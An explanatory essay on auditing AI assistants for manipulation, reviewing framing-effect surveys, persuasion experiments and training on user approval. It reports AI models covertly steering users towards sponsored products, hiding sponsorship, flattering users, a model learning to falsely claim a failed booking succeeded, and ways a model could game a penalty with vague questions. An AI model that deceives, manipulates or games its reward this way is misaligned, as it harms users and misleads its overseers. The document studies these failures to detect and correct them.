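### What 15 people can show

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many of the human ratings developers use to train language models don't express a settled preference. Their main evidence comes from two existing datasets, but they also surveyed 15 people to look for framing effects. Participants scored two pairs of items from 1 to 100, and the researchers considered the two versions in each pair equivalent.

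The mean scores of the two versions differed by 17.7 points on average. The difference was significant for one pair (p = 0.025) but not for the other. Two of the 15 participants (about 13%) changed a score by at least 15 points between versions. With so few participants, the true share in a similar population could plausibly be from 2% to 40%.

The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports a standard deviation of 11.5 for the 17.7. If this is the spread between the two pairs, the mean for one pair must have shifted by at least 25.8 points. Yet if two people had changed their scores by the maximum of 99 points and the other 13 by 14 points each, the mean would have shifted by only 25.3. One of the numbers may be wrong or may measure something the paper doesn't explain.

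The versions may also not have been equivalent. In one pair, participants judged how harmful it would be to answer a question about taking apart an app's software to find its weaknesses. One version asked how a security researcher would do this "without exploiting them", and the other asked for "detailed steps". A reader could reasonably consider the second request riskier.

A survey this small can still show that some people score similar requests very differently, and it can expose a confusing question before a larger study. Having each person score both versions makes the survey more sensitive, because differences between people matter less. But it can't give a reliable estimate of how common framing effects are, or show that a wording has none. If 15 shop owners each saw one of two wordings, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups would extend about 50 percentage points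 in each direction. Only an effect as large as the one in the disease problem would be detectable. Ghafouri and colleagues say they didn't design the survey as a controlled experiment.

### Effects that cancel out

The pair about the app also appears in one of the larger datasets, where 90 people rated both versions from 0 to 100. Of these raters, 22% changed their rating by more than 30 points, including one who gave the first version 93 and the second 12. But the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, leaving average ratings of 48.2 and 49.3, so an auditor who compared only the averages would have found almost no effect.

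The wording may not have caused all of these changes, because people also answer identical questions differently. In the other dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. An auditor can measure this inconsistency by showing some participants the same wording twice. If 15% of them changed their rating by more than 30 points, compared with 22% of the people who saw two different wordings, the wording would account for only about 7 of the 22 percentage points.

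Effects can also cancel when each person sees only one version. Suppose half the shop owners are new to the business and half are experienced:

| | Accept, assistant's wording | Accept, reference wording | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New owners | 55% | 40% | +15 |
| Experienced owners | 41% | 56% | −15 |
| Everyone | 48% | 48% | 0 |

The line about saving money attracts the new owners and perhaps sounds like advertising to the experienced ones. When all owners are tested together, the wording passes any equivalence test with enough participants, even though it changed the answers of at least 15% of them. Shu and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. Their conservative summaries had a significant effect only on readers who were already conservative, so the average across all readers understated the effect on that group.

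The auditor should therefore choose a few important groups in advance, such as new users or people with little money to lose, and recruit enough of each to test them separately. Comparing dozens of groups afterwards will usually turn up a difference by chance. Testing the chosen groups can still miss effects that cancel out, because opposite changes can also occur within a group.

### Which answer people would stand by

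The acceptance rates, 56% for one wording and 48% for the other, don't show which group decided better. The line about saving money may have made owners forget the outage. Or it may have corrected an exaggerated fear of a rare problem, in which case the assistant's wording led more people to the answer they would give after careful thought.

The auditor can get some evidence by inviting participants back a few days later. They would see both opening lines and the records behind the figures, take as long as they liked and decide again. If 10% of the people who first saw the assistant's wording changed their minds, compared with 4% of those who first saw the reference wording, the assistant's wording would have produced less durable answers. The auditor has to compare each person's two answers, because the totals would stay the same if equal numbers switched in each direction. Even then, some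 people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, and the framing of the second question can also affect what they choose.

Wording that changes opinions less can still mislead people. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 people simulated online discussions, some with AI summaries. When a summary gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, people moved further towards the majority than they did after reading the comments alone. Summaries that described the arguments in prose reduced opinion change, but in polarised discussions they did so by making the two sides seem more balanced than they were. An auditor who looked only for the smallest shift would have preferred the prose summaries despite this distortion.

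## Measuring manipulation over a whole conversation

Comparing opening lines works when the assistant asks one question. But a shop owner may exchange a dozen messages with the assistant before she decides about hosting, and she may change her mind for good reasons along the way. Suppose she wants to keep her current host because she believes any move takes a shop offline for a day. The assistant tells her that 98 of every 100 moves go smoothly, and she decides to move because of this new information. If the assistant had instead told her that serious owners don't stay with old hosts, she might have made the same decision, and a record of her preferences before and after would look the same.

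The auditor also has less control than in a test of wording. Participants ask different questions and get different replies, so two people in the same group may base their decisions on different facts.

### A design for conversations

The auditor records each participant's preference before and after the conversation. The two answers show whose preference changed and in which direction, but the auditor needs comparison groups to find out why. One group reads a balanced fact sheet and never talks to an AI. Another talks to an assistant that has no preferred option. Everyone else talks to an assistant that favours one host, which software picks at random. The choice is random because, if the assistant always favoured the better host, people might choose it on its merits.

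Suppose 400 shop owners in each group give these answers:

| Group | Would move, before | Would move, after |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced fact sheet, no AI | 40% | 52% |
| Neutral assistant | 40% | 55% |
| Assistant told to favour moving | 40% | 68% |
| Assistant told to favour the current host | 40% | 45% |

The third group shows a rise of 28 percentage points. The instruction to favour moving accounts for 13 of those points, give or take about 7. The other 15 also appear with the neutral assistant, and most of those appear with the fact sheet. An auditor who ran only the third group might blame the whole rise on the assistant's push.

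These groups show what the assistant can do when instructed. The auditor can test the assistant as users normally encounter it by leaving its instructions unchanged and randomising something that shouldn't matter to the owner, such as which host pays the developer a commission.

As in a test of wording, the final choice should have real consequences. Asking for a preference at the start can affect the result, since people who have just stated a view may defend it. The auditor can skip that question for some participants and check whether their final choices differ from the others'.

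### Google DeepMind's experiment

The March 2026 study by Akbulut and colleagues uses part of this design. Its nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India, with 10,101 participants in total. The assistant was Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100. About two-thirds then talked to the model for at least five turns, while the others turned over information cards on the screen. Everyone gave their position again and had a chance to act on it with bonus money (the table gives the US amounts):

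| Subject | The decision | What people could do with their bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition | Donate some of $3 to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one | Stake an extra $1 on the chosen split |
| Health | Which of two supplements to prefer, one more effective and one with fewer side effects | Give some up for a trial supply |

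The researchers had invented the campaign groups, the funds and the supplements.

The model always had a hidden goal of winning the person over to one side. Under *explicit steering*, it also had instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. Under *non-explicit steering*, it had no such instructions, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent information. Neither condition shows what Gemini does by default. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, describes the explicit instructions as a simulation of misuse.

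The researchers counted a belief as *flipped* if someone started on the opposite side of the midpoint and ended on the model's side. If someone already leaned the model's way or had no view, they counted the belief as *strengthened* when the person moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. These cut-offs lose some information, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 5 to 45 doesn't.

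Akbulut and colleagues report their results as *odds ratios*. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. Suppose 30% of one group and 20% of another change their minds:

> odds ratio = (30 / 70) / (20 / 80) ≈ 0.43 / 0.25 ≈ 1.71

A reader could easily take 1.71 to mean that 71% more people changed their minds, but the increase from 20% to 30% is only half. Like other relative figures, the ratio also doesn't show the starting level, but the study's published counts make it possible to calculate percentages:

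| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratio, explicit steering against cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy:** flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 |
| **Finance:** flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 |
| Staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 |
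| **Health:** flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |
| Strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 |
| Took the trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 |

The model had its largest effects in finance, the only subject where it clearly changed what people did with their money. On public policy, it changed beliefs and more people signed a petition (about 40% compared with 34%), but the difference in donations could be due to chance. On health, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

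The actions are harder to interpret than the beliefs. People in the finance experiments staked their bonus on their own final split, which shows that they were confident in it, but they could have been just as confident if they had ignored the model. The researchers also counted requests to consult a financial adviser as commitment to the new view, though these could equally be a sign of doubt.

Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. But the researchers pooled the AI and card groups for these tests, so the differences may reflect how readily people in each country change a rating or give up a bonus. They don't show that the model persuades people better in one country than in another.

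### What the AI is compared with

The cards in Google DeepMind's control group were one-sided. Someone in the finance experiment might read three arguments for the risky fund and three against the stable one. The odds ratios therefore compare one form of persuasion with another. They don't measure the effect of talking with the model relative to neutral information, and that effect could well be larger.

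The strength of the cards also affects the ranking of the three subjects. King writes that the AI was least effective on health, which is true relative to the cards. But the health cards were focus group reviews and seem to have been unusually persuasive, since 58% of the people who read them strengthened their view, compared with 17% in finance. Under explicit steering, the model flipped 55% of opposing views on health and 49% on public policy. The raw percentages don't settle which subject is riskier because the topics differ too much, and the odds ratios don't settle it either.

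A neutral assistant is a more useful baseline. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people rated four options for each of three hypothetical problems, talked to an assistant built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. Some people were given financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and others were given emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. For each problem, the researchers wrote one best option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap product with hidden subscription fees. A manipulative assistant secretly promoted one of the harmful options, while a neutral assistant tried to help.

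In the money problems, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative assistant and in 28.3% with the neutral one. In the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Without the neutral group, a reader might have attributed every harmful switch to manipulation. The neutral assistant also led people to switch to the best option in 31.7% of money cases, against 5.3% for the manipulative one, so conversation can clearly help people choose. (Sabour and colleagues give different figures for harmful money decisions in their abstract, 62.3% and 35.8%, but the effect size they report matches 61.4% and 28.3%.)

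Because the experiment had a best answer, the researchers could tell whether a change of mind was for the worse. Google DeepMind's policy and finance questions had no best answer. The experiment was less realistic, though, since a user rarely faces four options of which three are traps. The groups were also small, at about 39 people each.

### Real products and random sponsors

Shopping experiments can use real products and still randomise what the assistant favours. Tobias Werner and colleagues published an early one in 2024, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*. According to *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), the early consumer experiments used simple two-option choices or tightly constrained settings.

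Salvi and colleagues at Princeton University asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used a search page, and others talked to one of five recent AI models. Software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
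|---|---|---|
| First in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chat, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Promoted by a model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Promoted by a model told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column gives the average accuracy of people's guesses about which books the system had favoured, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero.

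This is strong evidence of steering, because the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest. A model that only helped readers find books they would enjoy would not be expected to recommend them more often. The gap between the second and third rows shows that the model's arguments mattered far more than the chat format or the order of the books. Results did not differ significantly between the five models.

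The effect of the labels is less certain. The difference of 5.7 points could be due to chance, and the researchers ran the labelled and covert groups two weeks after the others, so random assignment doesn't fully rule out other causes.

### Techniques and their effects

An auditor can measure a model's *propensity*, which is how often it uses manipulative techniques in a conversation, or its *efficacy*, which is how far people's beliefs or choices move as a result. Propensity is easier to measure, because a judge model can count the techniques without participants. These counts could substitute for measuring efficacy if they predicted it.

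In Google DeepMind's study, they didn't do so consistently. The researchers looked for eight techniques, or *cues*:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- turning the person against another group
- raising doubts about the people and institutions around them
- raising doubts about their own perception or memory
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the shares of people who changed their beliefs, signed the petition or donated didn't differ significantly between the two groups. In finance and health, explicit steering did affect some beliefs more, but the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations.

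Results for individual cues were also mixed. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in those where it attacked another group or raised doubts about their surroundings. No cue was significantly associated with what people did. The appeals to fear and guilt may have backfired, or the model may have used them mainly on people who were already resisting. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an experiment that assigned the cues at random.

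Errors by the judge model could also hide a relationship. On clear examples, the judge matched the experts' labels 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier judge had flagged, it matched ordinary raters' labels only 57.3% of the time. When experts labelled a small sample of these hard cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale like kappa's, and their agreement with the ordinary raters was slightly below zero. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge is closer to expert opinion than the ordinary raters are, but 0.15 is still very low. If trained people can't agree on whether a borderline reply appeals to fear, a rate such as 8.8% depends heavily on the judge's threshold for flagging a reply.

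Sabour and colleagues gave a third assistant both the hidden goal and a list of established psychological strategies. Harmful switches stayed about the same as with the hidden goal alone, at 59.6% for money problems and 41.5% for emotional ones.

Much of the influence may come from less obvious behaviour. Salvi and colleagues analysed the book conversations and found that the strongest predictors of choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. A reviewer who reads only the praise for the sponsored book would miss these tactics, and none of the eight cues describes them. The model adapted its tactics to each reader, so this finding is also an association.

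Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, isolated one such tactic. They asked 240 people to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, talk to an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and rank the stocks again. The AI gave everyone the same evidence in the same order, but for half of them it tailored the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their values and circumstances. In that half, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking were about twice as high. Matching the AI's conversational style to participants' personalities had no reliable effect.

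Framing can therefore steer people during a conversation even when the assistant's facts and recommendation stay the same. No group in the experiment used a neutral AI or worked without one, so the results show only what the personal framing added. The task also had several defensible answers, so the experiment can't show whether the framing led people to worse choices.

An audit should report both how often the assistant uses manipulative techniques and whether it changes participants' minds. An assistant that often uses guilt or false urgency has a fault even if participants resist it. If an assistant changes people's minds without any listed technique, it may be using a technique missing from the list. The second measure also counts people who changed their minds after hearing good reasons, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it *persuasive* efficacy.

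### What real conversations add

Experiments that instruct an assistant to cause these problems can't show how often they arise in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. To protect privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

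The most common severe problem was a distorted picture of reality, for example when Claude agreed that a user's relatives were part of a conspiracy. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. When the researchers included moderate cases of every kind, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for software development. An auditor could use these rates to decide which conversations to test first.

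The records also show behaviour that would probably not appear in an assigned task. Users often invited Claude's influence by asking whether a partner was manipulative or what to write to an ex, and many seemed to send Claude's draft word for word. An auditor who looks only for an assistant that pushes its own choice will overlook users who hand over the decision.

But the researchers couldn't establish from observation what caused a change, because nobody had recorded the users' preferences beforehand or assigned them to a different assistant, and they saw each conversation in isolation. They found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations and had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They think these figures are probably a lower bound, since a user who regrets following advice may never tell the assistant.

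The classifications are also rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A classifier that marked everything "mild" would be within one level except in severe cases. Anthropic also used its own model to judge its own product, so an outside check would be useful.

### Why users' ratings mislead

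User ratings may not reveal manipulation. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average where users had acted against their own values, probably because many of them had already expressed regret. The pattern could have other causes, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply, but a developer who trains a model on such ratings may reinforce manipulation.

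The experiments point the same way. In Sabour and colleagues' money problems, 86.8% of people found the manipulative assistant helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Rahman and colleagues found no detectable change in how people rated the AI's correctness, trustworthiness or five other qualities, although those who got the personal framing said they felt more influenced. (With 240 participants, the study can't rule out small differences.)

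Participants in Google DeepMind's study rated whether the model had given them a "balanced and objective perspective". On public policy, the model scored 3.7 out of 5 under non-explicit steering and 3.5 under explicit steering, even though its instructions were to argue for one side. People can't easily judge what a reply left out, even if they can judge whether it was clear and pleasant.

### Telling learning from manipulation

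Four tests can help an auditor decide whether a changed preference came from learning. Each needs the neutral group for comparison, because people also forget facts, regret decisions and change their minds after an honest conversation.

**Understanding.** The auditor asks factual questions before and after the conversation. If people who decided to move know the saving, the outage rate and the cost of an outage only afterwards, they have probably learned something. The auditor should ask about facts on both sides and score each side separately, since a steered owner may know about the $40 saving but not about the 2 outages in 100 moves.

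A quiz covers only the facts the auditor thought to include. It also can't show whether people used what they knew. An owner might answer every question correctly and still have moved because the assistant made her feel irresponsible.

**Disclosure and a second choice.** The auditor tells people what the assistant was trying to do and lets them choose again. Salvi and colleagues did this with their readers, who could keep the book or take $1 instead. In each group, 30% to 39% kept the book at first. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive model, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up.

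Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created real conviction. Their test may be too weak to support this, because participants could swap the book for a dollar but not for a different book, and the average title in the catalogue cost $7.40. A participant might think the sponsored book was worth more than $1 and still wish she had picked another. A better test would let participants swap the book for any other in the catalogue.

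People may also reject a good choice because they dislike having been tricked. The share who kept their book fell by 3.2 points even in the group where the chatbot described every book neutrally and barely affected their choices. It fell by 5.0 points among people who had seen the warning and the labels all along. Some of the drop therefore seems to be a reaction to the disclosure rather than a correction of the original choice. The auditor can estimate how many people would switch anyway by offering some participants a second choice without telling them anything new.

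**Later regret.** Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study sent messages Claude had drafted, then told it things like "it wasn't me". Such regret is good evidence that an action didn't reflect the person's own values.

The absence of regret is much weaker evidence. Most of the users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still believed it. Regret also depends on luck. Of 100 owners who move after a manipulative conversation, 98 will have no outage and may be happy with the move. An owner who decided carefully may still regret it if her shop goes offline. The auditor should therefore ask before people know how things turned out, and ask about their reasons as well as the decision, for example "Do the reasons you had for moving still convince you?"

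The effects of false urgency and guilt may wear off within days, so the auditor can ask users for their preference again after a few weeks. If those who talked to the steering assistant move further back toward their original preference than those who talked to the neutral one, temporary pressure probably caused some of the original change.

But a lasting change isn't necessarily a sound one. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which personalised conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. The effect of a conversation that created a false belief might last just as long. People also forget facts, so a preference based on learning can fade. An owner who has used the new host for a month may prefer it only because she is used to it. Some participants won't return, and if those who felt tricked are the most likely to drop out,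 the remaining answers will make preferences look more stable than they are.

### Deceiving participants

All of these experiments used an assistant that argued for a side, and most hid this from participants, because someone who knows that the assistant is trying to sell her the risky fund may behave differently. But researchers who hide this are treating participants in a way they would condemn in a product.

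Researchers usually limit the harm by choosing participants carefully and telling them the truth afterwards. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental health conditions, used hypothetical problems, and explained the best answer to each at the end. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had already agreed to take part in studies involving deception. Google DeepMind's participants had to watch a video about the study's true purpose and pass a quiz on it, which is a stronger safeguard than a page of text that people can skip.

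These precautions also make the results less representative. People who sign up for deception studies may be more suspicious than ordinary shoppers, and screening removes the people who may be easiest to manipulate. In Sharma and colleagues' data, about 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. An experiment that excludes such users can't show that an assistant is safe for them.

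Replacing human participants with language models avoids the ethical problem but changes the behaviour being tested. When Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play the participant, 64.5% of the assistant's replies under explicit steering contained a manipulative cue, about twice the rate with real people.

Auditors may not always need to deceive participants. In Salvi and colleagues' study, more than half of the readers chose a sponsored book even after a warning that the chatbot would promote some titles. An auditor could give a similar warning in the shop experiment and would probably still detect a strong push, though perhaps not a weak one. If some deception is unavoidable, the debriefing should correct each false or one-sided claim the participant saw. If she is told only that the assistant was biased, she has to guess which claims to disregard.

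The auditor also has to decide what happens to any money people lose because the assistant misled them. Paying everyone the full bonus at the end seems fair, but if word spreads among regular participants, they will stop treating the stakes as real.

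## Correcting an assistant that steers

If an audit finds that the shop assistant pushes owners towards moving, the developer has to find the cause before trying to fix the problem. A new button layout won't help if the model learned in training that a yes earns a reward, and retraining it won't help if a sponsor's instructions cause the push.

### Finding the cause

Steering can come from training on approval, from the operator (the business that deploys the assistant), from patterns in the text the model learned from, or from the interface. The developer can usually tell these apart by changing one thing at a time:

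| Likely cause | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Training on approval | Queries push towards whatever the assistant has proposed, and the push grew after training on users' reactions. |
| Operator's instructions | The push changes direction in a swap test and disappears when the auditor removes the instructions. |
| Training text | The model already used sales language before any training on approval, even where nobody gains from a yes. |
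| Interface | Raters find the text balanced, but acceptance changes when the auditor moves a button or clears a ticked box. |

Steering can have several causes at once, and the two that involve training are the hardest to separate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, both to training on people's preferences and to social norms that models absorb from text. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, considered it unclear how much each contributes. Finding out for a particular assistant requires testing earlier versions of the model, which usually only the developer has.

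### How training on approval produces steering

In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies, the developer scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more common. Suppose an accepted query scores 1 and a refused one scores 0. The shop assistant starts by using a slanted wording and the reference wording equally often, and owners accept the slanted wording 70% of the time and the reference wording 55% of the time.

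1. Out of 100 queries with each wording, owners accept 70 slanted ones and 55 balanced ones.
2. The developer keeps the 125 accepted queries and trains the model to write more like them. Slanted queries make up 56% of this set.
3. The model now writes the slanted wording 56% of the time, and the developer repeats the process.
4. After ten rounds, the model uses the slanted wording about 92% of the time.

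Nobody has checked whether the extra owners who said yes were better off. The slanted wording would win in the same way if it gained those acceptances through false statements, flattery or a clearer explanation of the move. The developer may not have meant to reward acceptance, but a score for completed tasks has a similar effect because the assistant can't complete a task the user has refused.

### Learning from answers the assistant can influence

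*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Reaching the goal of becoming a banker is worth 10 points and reaching the goal of becoming a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier.

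If both parents are sure to agree, it makes no difference which one the child asks. The learning process is *uninfluenceable*, because the answer depends only on facts the child can't change. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask, so the process is *riggable*. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is *unriggable*, because the child can't improve the odds of hearing "banker". It is still influenceable, because the choice of parent can change the answer the child gets.

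An assistant that words its own questions can choose between wordings much as the child chooses between parents. If it earns more from a yes, it has a reason to pick the wording that produces one, and it may even accept a loss to do so. If the child loses 1 point for asking the mother under either goal, it still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father.

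Armstrong and colleagues also simulated an agent that could predict that both parents would say "doctor". It avoided asking, because without an answer it could treat both goals as equally likely and collect the banker's reward. The agent scored 4.9 points by its own calculation, but −0.1 under the goal the parents would have given it, where it could have scored 0.9. An assistant that expects the user to say no has a similar reason to skip the question.

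Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the goal to what people would have said without the agent's involvement. For a decision query, the closest practical substitute is the answer people give to a reference wording that the assistant didn't write. They also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so developers can't expect to remove the problem completely.

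The child's goal changes in that example, but the parents' views don't. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider an AI that can change the preferences of the person it serves. Their invented user, Bob, doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his present preferences, but it turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100 by his new preferences. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, and plans at least three steps ahead, gets the highest total by converting him.

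Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's preferences should count. Counting only Bob's final preferences leaves the system free to convert him, while counting only his initial ones may hold him to views he would have outgrown. They also consider requiring that every version of Bob like the result at least as much as if the system had done nothing, but in his case only doing nothing meets that requirement. Each of the eight ways either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious.

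These toy models show which incentives can arise, but not how strong they are in a real assistant. They also show that a developer has to choose whether to use the shop owner's judgement from before the conversation, after it, or after she has seen the records.

### Experiments on training with user feedback

In 2024, Williams and colleagues tested the training problem by repeatedly training a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models playing the users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

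In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded it for doing so. This happened even when only 2% of users gave that reward, and the model behaved normally with the others. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the change.

The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lying, but the assistant began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This leading question is harder to detect than the lie. Adding ordinary safety data also did little to prevent harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

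No real users took part, but commercial developers have since had related problems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the reward that limited flattery. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chatbots in commercial use, reports that users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give one to the concrete answer that follows. Models that predicted these ratings therefore favoured long answers over questions. The team did not train directly on the predictions and used them only as one score among several for ranking replies.

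Training on ratings can therefore make an assistant ask too little as well as ask badly.

### Sponsors in the instructions

A model can also steer because its operator asked it to. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton University and the University of Washington had 23 models recommend flights. Hidden instructions encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. Each user could take a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

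Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor.

In another test, the user had already asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 81% to 94% of cases, depending on the user and the amount of reasoning. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers in any model's replies. But when the models mentioned a sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time, yet a rater checking only for slanted adjectives would have passed it, because it almost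 never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one requested.

The last test involved a user in financial trouble and sponsors that offered payday loans, which are very expensive short-term loans. The instructions were to promote the lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models promoted them at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 0% to 1% of cases.

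Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. They counted GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o as promoting payday lenders in all 200 trials. They searched replies for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so the count could include warnings against the lenders. After reading 30 replies, they estimated the rate of such errors at below 2%, but the true rate could be as high as 12% even if none of the 30 was a warning.

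In the replication, raising the airline's commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations by no more than 7 percentage points. An auditor who varied only the commission might wrongly conclude that sponsorship hardly mattered. Comparing runs with and without the sponsor's instructions is a better test.

### Rewarding answers that last

The most direct remedy for training on approval is to stop rewarding a yes and reward answers that users stand by. Suppose the owners in the earlier example decide again after seeing the full records, with these invented results for every 100 owners:

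| | Said yes | Still yes | Said no | Still no | Kept their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted wording | 70 | 52 | 30 | 29 | 81 |
| Reference wording | 55 | 51 | 45 | 43 | 94 |

The reference wording now scores higher, 94 to 81. The developer has to reward lasting refusals as well as lasting acceptances, because the slanted wording would still score higher, 52 to 51, if only lasting acceptances earned a reward.

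*RLHS* (2025) provides some evidence for this approach. It tested a method in which the people or models rating an assistant's advice first see a simulation of what happens next. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings served users better than training on immediate ratings, and satisfaction stayed high. The researchers caution that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over several stages.

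Later judgements take more effort to collect, and an assistant can influence them too. If the assistant writes the summary the owner reads before she decides again, it has a second chance to persuade her, so someone else should supply the records. The reward should also depend on her informed judgement rather than on whether her shop happened to go offline.

### Penalising the framing effect

A developer who keeps the reward for acceptance can subtract a penalty for the framing effect:

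> score = share who accept − weight × framing effect

The framing effect is the distance from the reference wording's acceptance rate, in either direction. The reference wording scores 0.55. The slanted wording scores 0.70 − weight × 0.15, which gives 0.625 with a weight of 0.5 and 0.40 with a weight of 2. The two tie at a weight of 1, and the reference wording scores higher only above that. This threshold is the same for any size of effect, because each extra point of acceptance adds one point to the score, and a penalty with a weight above 1 subtracts more than one.

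If the penalty applies only beyond an equivalence margin of 5 points, training favours a wording that raises acceptance by exactly 5 points. It is safer to penalise the whole effect in training and use the margin only in the audit.

This calculation doesn't show that the training would work in practice. Measuring the effect of one wording takes hundreds of people, since simulated users can't replace them, and a model may try thousands of wordings. The penalty is therefore more practical for choosing among a few common wordings than for scoring every query.

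### How a model can game the penalty

A model can avoid the penalty by asking vague questions. A developer who doesn't have a reference wording for every query might compare paraphrases that the model wrote itself. Users might accept both "Shall I improve your hosting?" and "Would you like better hosting?" 70% of the time, because neither mentions an outage. The framing effect between them would then be zero, so they would score better than the balanced question. The developer should score only queries that give all the material facts, and someone other than the model should write the reference.

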